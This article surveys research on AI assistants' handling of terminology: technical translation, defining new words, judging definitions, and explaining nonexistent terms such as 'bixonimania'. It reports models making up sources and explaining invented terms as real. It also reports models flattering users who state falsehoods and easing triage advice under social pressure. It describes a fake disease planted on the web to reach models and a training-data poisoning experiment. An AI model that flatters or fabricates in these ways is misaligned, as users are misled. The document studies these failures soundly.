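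Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall and GPT-4o did worst. The GPT models did better when they also had to translate the sentence, while Claude did better when it only had to find the term. The researchers judged no model accurate enough to replace the specialist texts.

Most of the errors would get past a reader who knows French but not geology. For "mineral assemblage", one answer was "assemblage minéral", while geologists usually write "assemblage minéralogique". A geologist would understand the first version but notice that an outsider had written it. Other errors changed the meaning, such as "recyclage" (recycling) for the "cycling" of volatile elements through the Earth. Minder and colleagues point out that a nearly correct answer can still help a translator, who can search specialist texts for "assemblage" and quickly find the usual form. The translator needs to have those texts and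 know how to search them.

They also asked Claude to support each French term with a published source and a sentence from it, and told it not to invent any. Most of the sources didn't exist, at least in French, and the researchers couldn't find any of the sentences. The terms were also less accurate than before, though this may have been chance, since results vary between runs. The models' stated confidence was only slightly more useful. It was somewhat higher on average for right answers, but often high for wrong ones too.

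Heinisch found that assistants had trouble keeping to one country's terms. She asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot for terms used in admission to Austrian universities. German and Austrian universities use the same language under different legal systems, and the assistants mixed their terms even when the prompt specified "Austrian German" or the Austrian higher education system. They also made up terms. ChatGPT listed "fachgebundene Universitätsreife" as a kind of entrance qualification, but the real term is "fachgebundene Hochschulreife". "Universität" and "Hochschule" both refer to higher education, so the invented term looks just as plausible to an outsider. Heinisch gives examples instead of error rates, and the ChatGPT model she used, GPT-4o-mini, is now old. Still, her results suggest that naming the country in the prompt doesn't guarantee the right term.

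Technical terms are harder to translate from an ancient language with little surviving technical text. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports experts' judgments of three commercial models' translations of Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. It recommends treating technical vocabulary as provisional even when the translation is fluent, though its sample was too small to measure precisely how quality depends on a term's rarity.

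### What rare and new words mean

For ordinary English words, assistants seem to be about as good as dictionaries. *word definitions from large language models* (2025) compared definitions by versions of ChatGPT with those in three published dictionaries and described ChatGPT's as "highly accurate, comparable to traditional dictionaries". The dictionaries' wording was more alike, but that is no reason to prefer them.

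A model can use a word without being able to define it. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested small models that had been heavily compressed to run on ordinary computers. The 429 test words, such as "pusillanimous" and "gasconade", typically occur about once in 4.6 million words of English. The compressed models still wrote such words but could no longer define them. The large models behind commercial assistants are very different, so this result may not apply to them. Still, it shows that a model's use of a rare word is weak evidence that the model can explain it.

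AI models have more trouble defining new words. For *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected and dated 4,271 recent Korean words and phrases and tested how well 21 models could define them. One of these words combines a syllable from each of three words and means a sudden awkward silence. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly defined 57.5% of the words that appeared before the end of its training data and 19.5% of those that appeared later. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 64.9% and 25.8%. The grading was strict, since partly right definitions and "I don't know" both counted as wrong.

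The models did poorly even on words from the last year their training covered. Kim and colleagues looked more closely at five models, which defined only 13–30% of these words, probably because little had been written using them yet. Searching the web only partly closed the gap.

Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a sentence that used the word raised its score on the newest words from 19.5% to 41.5%. It therefore helps to paste in the whole sentence when looking up an unfamiliar word, though even then the model failed to give a fully correct definition more than half the time.

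How a term was formed also mattered. The companies' models did best on official and institutional terms, most of which are self-explanatory strings of nouns, and worst on slang, about half of which is blends and abbreviations. English probably has a similar contrast, such as between "door sweep" and "astragal".

Kim and colleagues also gave models the building blocks of words they couldn't define and asked them to form the word. A typical model combined the parts the way Korean speakers do 82% of the time, but it produced the actual word much less often. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the actual word most often, in 61–65% of cases, depending on how much else it was told. This helps explain why wrong terms can be so convincing, since the model follows the ordinary rules for making words, and those rules allow many words that nobody uses.

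The models did far better when they only had to choose the missing word in a sentence from four options. GPT-5.6 Sol got 97.8% of the older words and all of the newer ones right. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a model look better at vocabulary than users would find it, since they rarely supply the options. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions for medical terms, giving a sentence from a patient's record and asking for the best definition of a word such as "aorta".

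A model's country of origin may also matter. Han and de Schryver (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture China’s Emerging Economic Neoconcepts Lexicographically?*, asked two American and two Chinese models to explain five new Chinese terms for informal business practices. The Chinese models appeared to do better, but five terms are too few to establish a general difference. Still, it would make sense for a model to know more about a country's usage if that country's texts make up more of its training data.

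### Asking whether a definition is correct

Users also ask whether a definition they already have is right. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested this with ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international standard that defines systems and software engineering vocabulary. The standard contains 5,381 definitions, drawn from 141 other standards.

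To make a plausible false version of each definition, the researchers' software first tried to delete one phrase while keeping the sentence grammatical. The standard defines a hyperparameter, for example, as a variable that determines the structure "of a neural network" and how it is trained, and the software removed the quoted words. If it couldn't find a suitable phrase, it replaced individual words with others that had related but different meanings. In the definition of "ontology", "terms" became "relation" and "knowledge" became "aspects". It also swapped pairs such as "source" and "target". Deletion produced 2,678 false definitions and substitution produced 1,940. The researchers dropped the 763 definitions that neither method could handle, which left 4,618 correct definitions and a false version of each.

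Every model received the question "Is this technical definition correct?", followed by a definition, and had to answer true or false and explain why. "With reasoning" in the table means the model wrote out its working before answering.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted, % | False definitions rejected, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8 | 94.4 |
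| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9 | 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3 | 96.2 |

Five of the six configurations rejected most of the definitions they were given, so they caught nearly all the false ones but also rejected most of the correct ones. Ejaz and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that models would recognize correct definitions almost perfectly and struggle with false ones. Opus 4.6 was more lenient, accepting more of both the correct and the false definitions. If half of the definitions were correct, the six configurations would be right between 56% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

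The researchers read 200 explanations from each configuration. When GPT-5.2 with reasoning wrongly rejected a definition, its criticism was accurate but too strict in 62% of cases. For the other five configurations, 86% to 98% of such explanations relied on a misreading or an invented fault.

Substituted words were easier to catch than missing phrases. GPT-5.2 with reasoning rejected 99.0% of the definitions with substitutions and 93.9% of those with deletions, while Opus rejected 83.2% and 48.4%. A wrong word can look odd in its sentence, but a shortened definition still reads well, so a reader has to know what is supposed to be there to notice the omission.

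A model can overlook a gap in a definition by filling it in, as happened with the standard's entry for "standby redundancy". The term means keeping spare components switched off until a failure occurs "in a primary element". The software removed those last four words, leaving open what has to fail. GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted the shortened version, but explained that the spare starts up when the primary element fails, restoring the missing information without comment. Opus accepted the shortened version too, and made the same kind of mistake with "demand paging", a way of moving data into a computer's main memory only when needed. The false version omitted where the data goes, and Opus supplied the destination in its explanation.

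People usually want an assistant to fill gaps like this, since it lets them ask vague questions. But when they ask it to check a text, the gap stays in the text, and the next reader may not fill it in the same way.

### Did the models know which term was being defined?

The prompt printed in the paper has a slot for the definition but none for the term. Unless the researchers included the term in the text that filled the slot, the models had to judge each definition without being given the term. The standard's definitions don't usually contain the term they define. The one for "hyperparameter", for example, refers only to a variable and a neural network. Someone asked whether "a strip that covers the gap between two doors" is a correct definition would want to know which term it was meant to define.

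If the prompts left out the term, 33.2% doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 would accept a correct definition of a term that the user names, because it may have rejected some definitions after guessing the wrong term. The researchers' categories for explanations include ones that misidentify the concept, which would fit, though a model can also do that when given the term. The results for deletions are also harder to interpret, because a definition that has lost a phrase may correctly describe something broader. The results for substitutions are less affected, since "a domain of aspects" reads strangely whatever the term is. If the prompts did include the term, the finding of a strong bias toward rejection stands.

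Even when the term is given, the standard isn't the only authority on its meaning. According to the standard's scope statement, reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *Systems and software engineering*, the definitions are for general use, and a restricted application might need a more specific one. A model that calls a definition incomplete may be applying the stricter usage of a particular specialty. Ejaz and colleagues considered this but saw no sign that the models favored definitions from other standards, since most mistakes were plain errors of reasoning.

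They also used only one wording of the prompt, and all the models they tested now have successors, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The exact percentages are weak evidence of how the newer models perform, but the two kinds of error are worth measuring separately for any model.

### What a verdict of "incorrect" is worth

How reliable a verdict is depends on what share of the definitions users ask about are correct. Suppose users ask about 1,000 definitions, of which 900 are correct. At the rates Ejaz and colleagues measured, GPT-5.2 with reasoning would accept 299 of the correct definitions and reject 601. It would accept 4 of the 100 wrong ones and reject 96. Only 96 of its 697 rejections (about 14%) would therefore be right, compared with 299 of its 303 acceptances (about 99%).

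In general, if c is the share of definitions that are correct, a the share of correct ones the model accepts, and r the share of wrong ones it rejects, the chance that "incorrect" is right is

(1 − c) × r / [(1 − c) × r + c × (1 − a)]

Before asking the model, the user could assume a 90% chance that the definition was correct. After a verdict of "incorrect", the chance is still 86%, so rewriting the definition would usually make it worse. After a verdict of "correct", the chance of an error drops from 10% to about 1%, but the model gives that verdict for only 30% of the definitions.

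Opus 4.6 is less one-sided. Under the same assumptions, it accepts 71% of the definitions. It is right 95% of the time when it labels a definition correct and 22% of the time when it labels one incorrect. Someone who wants to approve a glossary with few errors would prefer GPT-5.2 and look up everything it rejects, but Opus would be more useful to someone who can't look up 700 definitions.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that 90% of the definitions are correct. If only half were correct, as in the experiment, GPT-5.2's "incorrect" would be right 59% of the time. It would be right more often than wrong only if at least 41% of the definitions were wrong. That might be true of a student's practice answers but is unlikely for definitions copied from a textbook.

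Users' mistakes may also differ from the software's. People often give a good definition of the wrong term. Ejaz and colleagues mention two terms that engineers keep apart, verification (checking whether a product meets its specification) and validation (checking whether it meets the user's needs). If someone swaps the two definitions, each still makes sense on its own, and a model can spot the error only by comparing the definition with the term. Deleting phrases and replacing words doesn't test whether a model can make that comparison.

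### Which questions the tests leave open

Of the five kinds of reference question, plain facts have by far the most evidence. In tests of word meaning, models did well on ordinary English words and poorly on very new Korean ones. There is much less evidence on established technical terms such as "multiplexer", but these appear in textbooks, so models probably do well on them. Reverse lookup, which means finding a term from its description, works well for everyday nouns, but the accuracy figures come from models of 2024 or earlier. For specialist vocabulary, the nearest evidence comes from translation studies, where the model starts from an English term instead of a description. One large experiment tested whether models can confirm a definition, but the models may not have been told which term they were judging.

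None of these studies directly tests the choice between two technical terms. The multiple-choice task in KoAGE is similar, but its options always include the right word. If a user is hesitating between "astragal" and "mullion", both could be wrong, and an assistant might pick the better of the two. A useful test would include cases where neither term is right.

The warehouse question combines several of these gaps, because it is a reverse lookup for a specialist part whose name can mean something else in another region. To test such questions properly, researchers would need descriptions from people who don't know the word and a record of what different trades and countries call the thing. Scoring against a single expected word would not be enough, because it would mark the nurse's "epinephrine" as simply right or wrong.

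## What happens when the term asked about does not exist?

Suppose an AI assistant makes up the term "leaf batten", and it ends up in a warehouse's inspection report. The warehouse's owner reads it and asks a second assistant what it means. The right answer is that no such part seems to exist, but the second assistant might well explain that a leaf batten is a strip along the edge of a door that covers the gap. The owner would then think that two assistants agree, although the second only guessed the meaning of a term the first made up.

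An assistant can end up explaining a nonexistent term in two ways. The user may ask about a term the model has never encountered, and the model makes up a meaning. Or the false term may already appear in the model's training data or in search results, and the assistant repeats it.

### Invented sayings and invented symptoms

In April 2025, people found that if they searched Google for a made-up saying followed by the word "meaning", AI Overviews, the AI summaries above the search results, would often explain it. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice". According to Google's summary, it meant that you can't trick someone twice. For "never throw a poodle at a pig", the summary gave a biblical origin.

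The badger explanation is a sensible guess at what such a saying would mean, and a person might make the same guess. The mistake was presenting it as the meaning of an existing saying. The biblical origin is a worse error because it is a historical claim that nobody could work out from the words. Google replied that when a search makes no sense, its systems look for the most relevant results in the little web content available. People mostly shared the searches that produced a made-up explanation, so we can't tell from the screenshots how often this happened.

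Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, measured the same fault in medicine. Each of the 300 patient cases they wrote, which doctors checked, included one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. They gave the cases to six models and counted an error whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

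Without a warning in the prompt, the models made this error in 50% to 82% of cases, with an average of 66%. Removing randomness from token selection made no significant difference, so chance alone does not explain the errors.

The researchers then added a caution to the prompt. It was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where most of the team works. The average error rate fell to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, fell from 53% to 23%. One of the researchers says in the press release that the reminder cut errors "nearly in half", which is roughly true of GPT-4o, but the average fell by only a third.

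Newer models are not necessarily better at this. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with GPT-5, which accepted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs. A cautionary prompt reduced this to 7.67%. GPT-5 could therefore avoid most of these errors but usually didn't unless told to be careful, which fits the finding that models often have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar but don't act on it.

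### A 2026 test with invented dental devices

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics in May and June 2026, without search. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, the newest of the five. Forty-five questions contained something invented. In 20 of them, the invented thing was the subject of the question. The other 25 were realistic clinical questions with a false detail, such as a nonexistent type of dental bracket listed among real ones.

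An advantage of this design is that nobody has to judge whether an explanation of an invented device is accurate. The researchers found errors that could change a patient's treatment in 60 of the 225 answers to questions with an invented element (26.7%), but in 5 of the other 275 (1.8%). The error rate was similar whether the invented element was the subject of the question (29.0%) or a passing detail (24.8%).

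Allaf and Ozcan point out that their scoring rules account for part of this contrast. An answer could count as describing a nonexistent treatment only if the question named something invented, so the rules would miss a treatment a model made up by itself. The software also identified most of these errors indirectly, by looking for answers of at least 500 characters that contained none of 36 patterns of cautious wording. A long answer that flatly denied the thing's existence would count as an error unless the denial matched one of those patterns.

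The same software found 98 answers that described nonexistent appliances, the type of error closest to the leaf batten case. A clinic might try to order such an appliance, so Allaf and Ozcan class these answers as a waste of time and money rather than a danger to patients.

Claude Opus 4.5 expressed doubt in 42.2% of its answers to questions with an invented element, compared with 8.9% for the open model Llama 3.3. All five models now have successors, but some later models still claim to recognize invented names.

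### What suspicion costs

One line of caution works well, but developers don't add it to every conversation. A model that flags more terms as possibly nonexistent will also flag some real ones.

Suppose that one in every 100 unfamiliar terms people ask about doesn't exist. A warning that reduces wrong explanations of such terms from 65% to 8% would prevent about 0.6 errors per 100 questions. But if it also led the assistant to dismiss 1% of the 99 real terms, it would cause about one new error. (Both 1% figures are invented for illustration.) The assistant would probably be most likely to dismiss rare but real words like "astragal".

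Many terms that don't exist are misspellings of real ones. Someone who types "astragel" wants to know about the astragal, and an assistant that insists astragels don't exist would be correct but unhelpful. In Omar's cases and the made-up sayings, the false term didn't correspond to a real one, so interpreting it generously could only do harm.

### Bixonimania

An assistant can also go wrong when the user has not introduced a false term. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, demonstrated this by inventing bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discolored eyelids. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into a language model's answers.

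Her team published the first of two blog posts in March 2024. In late April and early May, it added two papers on a preprint server, a site where researchers post work before other scientists have reviewed it. The papers contained many warnings:

- The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser".
- His university doesn't exist, and neither does the city it is supposedly in.
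- The text said, "This entire paper is made up", and described the 50 participants as made up too.
- The acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

The name was another clue, since doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, not for skin problems.

Assistants were treating the invented disease as real by April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said that too much exposure to blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it.

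Some of these answers are better evidence than others. Copilot's remark could apply to any disease, so a model that had never seen the word might have written it, just as Google's summary explained the badger saying. Gemini's answer gives a cause that nobody could guess from the name, so it almost certainly came from the planted texts. The best evidence comes from answers in which the assistant produced the word without being given it. Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms such as pink eyelids, and the assistants first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. This was a reverse lookup, so someone who had never heard of the disease could have received the same answer.

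She had expected the word to reach the models through Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages that developers use for training. But the first answers came within about six weeks of the first blog post, and developers usually need months to train and release a model. Search is a likelier explanation for those early answers. Later models may have learned the word in training, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between search and training.

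### From an invented disease to a journal article

In November 2024 the medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence in its discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure" and says research into how it works is underway. That sentence cites the second fake preprint, whose title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design". The journal's reviewers and editors did not catch the false claim.

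Osmanovic Thunström believes that this article made the models more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but showing it would require comparing the same assistants' answers before and after publication. The newsletter aicentral reports that she also suspects researchers use AI tools to compile references without reading them. If that happened here, an assistant's error entered the literature and then became a source for other assistants. But the three dermatologists could also have found the preprint with an ordinary search.

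*Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026, 16 months after publishing it and only after a reporter from *Nature* asked about it. *Nature* published its story a week later. Futurism reports that in March, ChatGPT told the magazine that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but treated the disease as real a few days later. OpenAI replied that its models had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information.

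Several assistants have since begun to answer correctly. A search for the word now returns many articles about the hoax, so the correct answers aren't good evidence that the assistants weigh sources better than before. A fair retest would need a new invented disease.

### A method nobody uses

Osmanovic Thunström created her false term on purpose, but "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen by accident. No such laboratory method exists, although the term sounds like one. The real method is scanning electron microscopy, which forms an image by moving a beam of electrons across a surface.

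*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two unrelated errors. The first came from digitizing papers from the 1950s that were printed in two columns. In one of them, "vegetative" appeared in the left column across from "electron microscopy" in the right, and the software read straight across the page and joined them. The second was a translation error. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019, used the false term in their English text.

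Either error alone could have produced the phrase. The translation error explains the Iranian papers better, because their authors would have had little reason to copy a garbled scan of an article about bacteria.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers and seeing how they continued the text. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. A version of GPT-3.5 gave the false term 2.2 times the probability of the next alternative. The error also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

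The researchers compared what is known of the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. GPT-3's training data included part of that archive, and the two older models' data did not. But GPT-3 is also far larger, and larger models memorize more of their training data, so the comparison can't settle the question. The test also gave the models the text that originally preceded the phrase. Someone who instead asked an assistant for the name of the method that scans a surface with electrons would very probably get the right term.

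By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers. According to Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn research, a Russian chemist using a pseudonym noticed it in 2022 in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. Springer Nature retracted that paper in 2024, and another publisher, MDPI, corrected "vegetative" to "scanning" in a second paper.

When the phrase appeared in a third paper, Elsevier at first defended it. The journal's editor considered it an acceptable short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. The editor had found a reasonable meaning for a meaningless phrase, much as Google's summary did with the badger.

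It is less clear how much AI contributed to the spread. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, when researchers began using language models to write and translate. But it had already appeared in print before then, and later authors may have copied it. Investigators also treat it as a possible sign of a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of fake research. Paper mills reuse text with or without AI.

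### Doubting the question or weighing the sources

When a user asks about a false term, the assistant needs to consider that the term may not exist. Researchers have found signals inside models that mark unfamiliar names, and these could help. A search could also help if the assistant treats a lack of results as a sign that the term may not exist. The Google case shows that searching isn't enough if the software then explains the term anyway.

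Neither remedy works once the false term is in the training text or on the web. Nothing then marks the word as unfamiliar to the model, and a search makes matters worse by returning pages that contain the error. The one-line caution that helped GPT-5 would probably help less too, because it was about errors in the user's information, and someone who only describes pink eyelids has said nothing false.

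In that case, the assistant has to weigh its sources. By the end of 2024, bixonimania had two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article behind it, all of which go back to one team. An assistant that counts mentions will find the disease moderately well supported. Following the references back leads to a paper that says it is made up, but assistants often see only extracts from the pages they find, and the extract may not include that statement.

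Removing false text before training is hard as well. Snoswell and colleagues note that a filter for the words "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete the articles that explain the mistake, and that such filters only work for errors somebody has already found. Even small amounts of false text can matter. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers increased by 4.8% on prompts designed to provoke them, but the model's scores on standard tests stayed the same.

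Alber and colleagues also checked the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. This caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, though nearly one in five of its warnings was false. Such a check might well have flagged the made-up term bixonimania, because no established database would have listed it, but it could also wrongly flag a real disease that doctors had only just described.

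Some cases call for both remedies. A doctor who pastes a patient's record into an assistant supplies the text, but the model receives it as a source. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* summarizes a February 2026 study that tested nine models with more than a million prompts. The models sometimes repeated false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions.

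### People were fooled too

One reply is that these cases reveal as much about people as about AI. *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, a commentary from the vaccine alliance Gavi, treats bixonimania as a lesson in whom people choose to trust. Three dermatologists did cite a paper by a "lying loser", and an editor defended a method that doesn't exist.

People also claim to know terms that researchers have invented. In experiments published in 2015, the psychologists Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how well they knew financial terms, including fictitious ones such as "pre-rated stocks". Many people claimed some knowledge of the fictitious terms, especially people who thought they knew a lot about finance.

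Reference books have made the same kind of error. In 1934 *Webster's New International Dictionary* included "dord", supposedly a word for density in physics and chemistry. An editor had misread a slip that read "D or d", which was meant for the list of abbreviations. Another editor noticed in 1939 that the entry had no etymology, and the publisher eventually removed it.

The comparison is fair, and assistants shouldn't be held to a standard that journals and dictionaries don't meet. But the errors don't spread the same way. A reader had to open the dictionary at "dord" to be misled by it, while an assistant could suggest bixonimania to anyone who mentioned sore eyes and a computer. The publisher could also correct "dord" by changing one entry, but a model has no such entry to change.

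### How often do users meet such terms?

The error rates in these studies apply only to questions that contain a false term. If GPT-5 explains 65% of invented medical details, the effect on users depends on how often their questions contain one, and none of the studies measured that. Allaf and Ozcan call their questions a stress test and warn against reading the results as error rates for ordinary use.

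No one knows how many people an assistant has told that they might have bixonimania. In May 2026 a widely shared thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with it. As aicentral explains, that figure is OpenAI's estimate of all the health questions ChatGPT receives in a day.

Few users will deliberately invent a disease or a proverb, but they may mishear a word on a building site, misremember one from a lecture, or copy a nonexistent one from a document that an assistant helped to write. Such copying may become more common as assistants write more text. AI companies could estimate how many questions involve nonexistent terms by sampling questions that contain a term found in no dictionary, database or older web page, and checking how many of those terms are real.

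## How does the conversation change the answer?

What a user writes before and after a question can change the answer. Added detail can help the assistant pick the right sense of a word. If the user says something mistaken, though, the assistant may get a fact wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

### What librarians ask before they answer

Someone who asks a librarian for "something on doors" may want only the name of a metal strip. In 1968 Robert Taylor, who had interviewed librarians at specialist libraries, explained why people so often don't begin by asking for what they really want. They start with a vague sense that they need to know something, describe it loosely to themselves, and then form a clear question. At the desk they ask a compromise version of it, worded to suit what they think the library can supply.

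The librarian has to work back from that wording to the need behind it by asking questions. Librarians call this the reference interview. Taylor thought it should establish the subject, the person's purpose and background, how the question fits the way the library arranges its material, and what kind of answer the person would accept.

One such question would have helped the nurse in Leeds who wanted the correct name of a drug. If the assistant had asked where people would use the kit, it could have chosen between "adrenaline" and "epinephrine". An assistant may need to ask less often than a librarian, because a user who pastes in an inspection report has already shown what the answer is for. But many users give no context.

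Assistants can ask clarifying questions, but there is little evidence on how often they do. Omar Shaikh and colleagues reported in 2025 that assistants were about a third as likely to start a clarification as people talking to each other, though the models they studied are now old. None of the three assistants that misread "PGGB" asked where the user had seen the letters. Tests of factual knowledge give developers little reason to make assistants ask more often, because test designers try to remove every ambiguity, and a model that replied with a question would presumably get no credit.

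### Capable models, poor results

The best evidence of what information is lost between a user and a model comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oxford-led experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, each with an agreed best course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

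When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

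In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, which is roughly 26 percentage points lower than the models managed on their own. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them relevant. Participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones, since 38.7% of the conditions they listed were relevant.

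Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user gave only part of the necessary information in the first message. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Some users also narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?". The researchers point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. Someone doing a reverse lookup may not know which details matter either. The person in the warehouse doesn't know that it matters whether the strip is fixed to one of the doors or stands between them, and may describe only its color.

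The result may not apply to current assistants. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and they note that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, though it is unclear whether their users would do better too. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with people and newer models. Simulated users would be a poor substitute. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, and its results in the ten scenarios did not predict theirs.

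In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a related test without human participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave OpenAI's health product 60 written cases under 16 conditions and found that it recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test resembled an exam rather than normal use, because it forced the model to choose from four lettered answers and stopped it from asking clarifying questions. They wrote patient-style messages for a partial replication on five newer models. Their objection also holds for reference questions, since a test that doesn't let the model ask questions can't measure what a reference interview would add.

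### When the request contains a mistake

The ChatGPT Health test also included messages in which the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the odds that the product changed its advice 11.7 times as high, and most of the changes were toward less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6), but even the low end is a clear increase.

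Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Training on people's ratings probably contributes to it. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed such ratings in 2023 and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views.

An assistant can tacitly agree with a false belief by fulfilling a request that mentions it without correcting it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this with false statements made from the wrong options in a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, such as "Sunspots increase every one hundred years" (the real cycle is about eleven years). The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2,685 false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba.

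Each statement appeared in two kinds of message. One kind asked whether the statement was true. In the other, a student or professor presented the statement as something they had found out. The student wanted search terms and study resources on the subject, and the professor wanted academic papers. Some of these messages named a source for the statement, such as a textbook, a friend or the internet.

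A language model then labeled phrases in the replies that challenged, praised or confirmed the statement. Some challenges were explicit ("is false") and others were indirect ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"). Native speakers checked the labeling method on 1,000 lines and mostly agreed with it.

Models pushed back on false statements in 65.3% of replies to students and professors. Most of the models pushed back more often when asked directly whether the same statements were true, so in many cases they could have recognized the error. The difference was small for the two Qwen models. Models objected less to a statement from a textbook than to one from a friend. That makes some sense as a general policy, because textbooks are more reliable than friends, but here the statement was false either way.

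Many of the corrections were also hard to recognize. Of all replies to students and professors, 65.3% pushed back, but 29.4% both pushed back and affirmed the statement. That leaves about 36% that pushed back without also praising or confirming the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two in 60.1% of its replies. Most models tended to put the affirmation first, so a reader who stopped early would have seen only that. Typically, less than half of the replies that pushed back explicitly refuted the error, and in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba most used only indirect wording.

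### Do readers notice the correction?

To test how such replies affect readers, the researchers recruited 300 paid online participants who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each participant rated the accuracy of five false statements from 1 to 5, before and after reading a model's reply to the student's request. Depending on the group, the replies refuted the statement explicitly, pushed back only indirectly, affirmed it before pushing back indirectly, or only affirmed it. To disguise the study's purpose, the researchers asked participants to judge the suggestions and list three search terms they would use.

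Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered accuracy ratings for the false statement. Even then, English speakers rated it inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. With indirect pushback alone, the rates were 28.7% and 28.6%.

One reason is the length of the replies. They averaged 46.7 lines, and the pushback took up two or three of them. A participant or a real student looking for search terms could easily skip those lines. The subjects were also difficult, so some readers may have noticed the objection without understanding it.

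The results for Chinese speakers don't fit the pattern, because only replies that affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly had a significant effect on them. This may reflect a different way of reading indirect language, but the groups were small, with only 25 people each if the researchers divided the 300 participants evenly by language and type of reply. The advantage of explicit refutation is plausible and agrees with older advice to use phrases such as "This is incorrect" in textbooks, but the percentages could change a good deal in a larger study.

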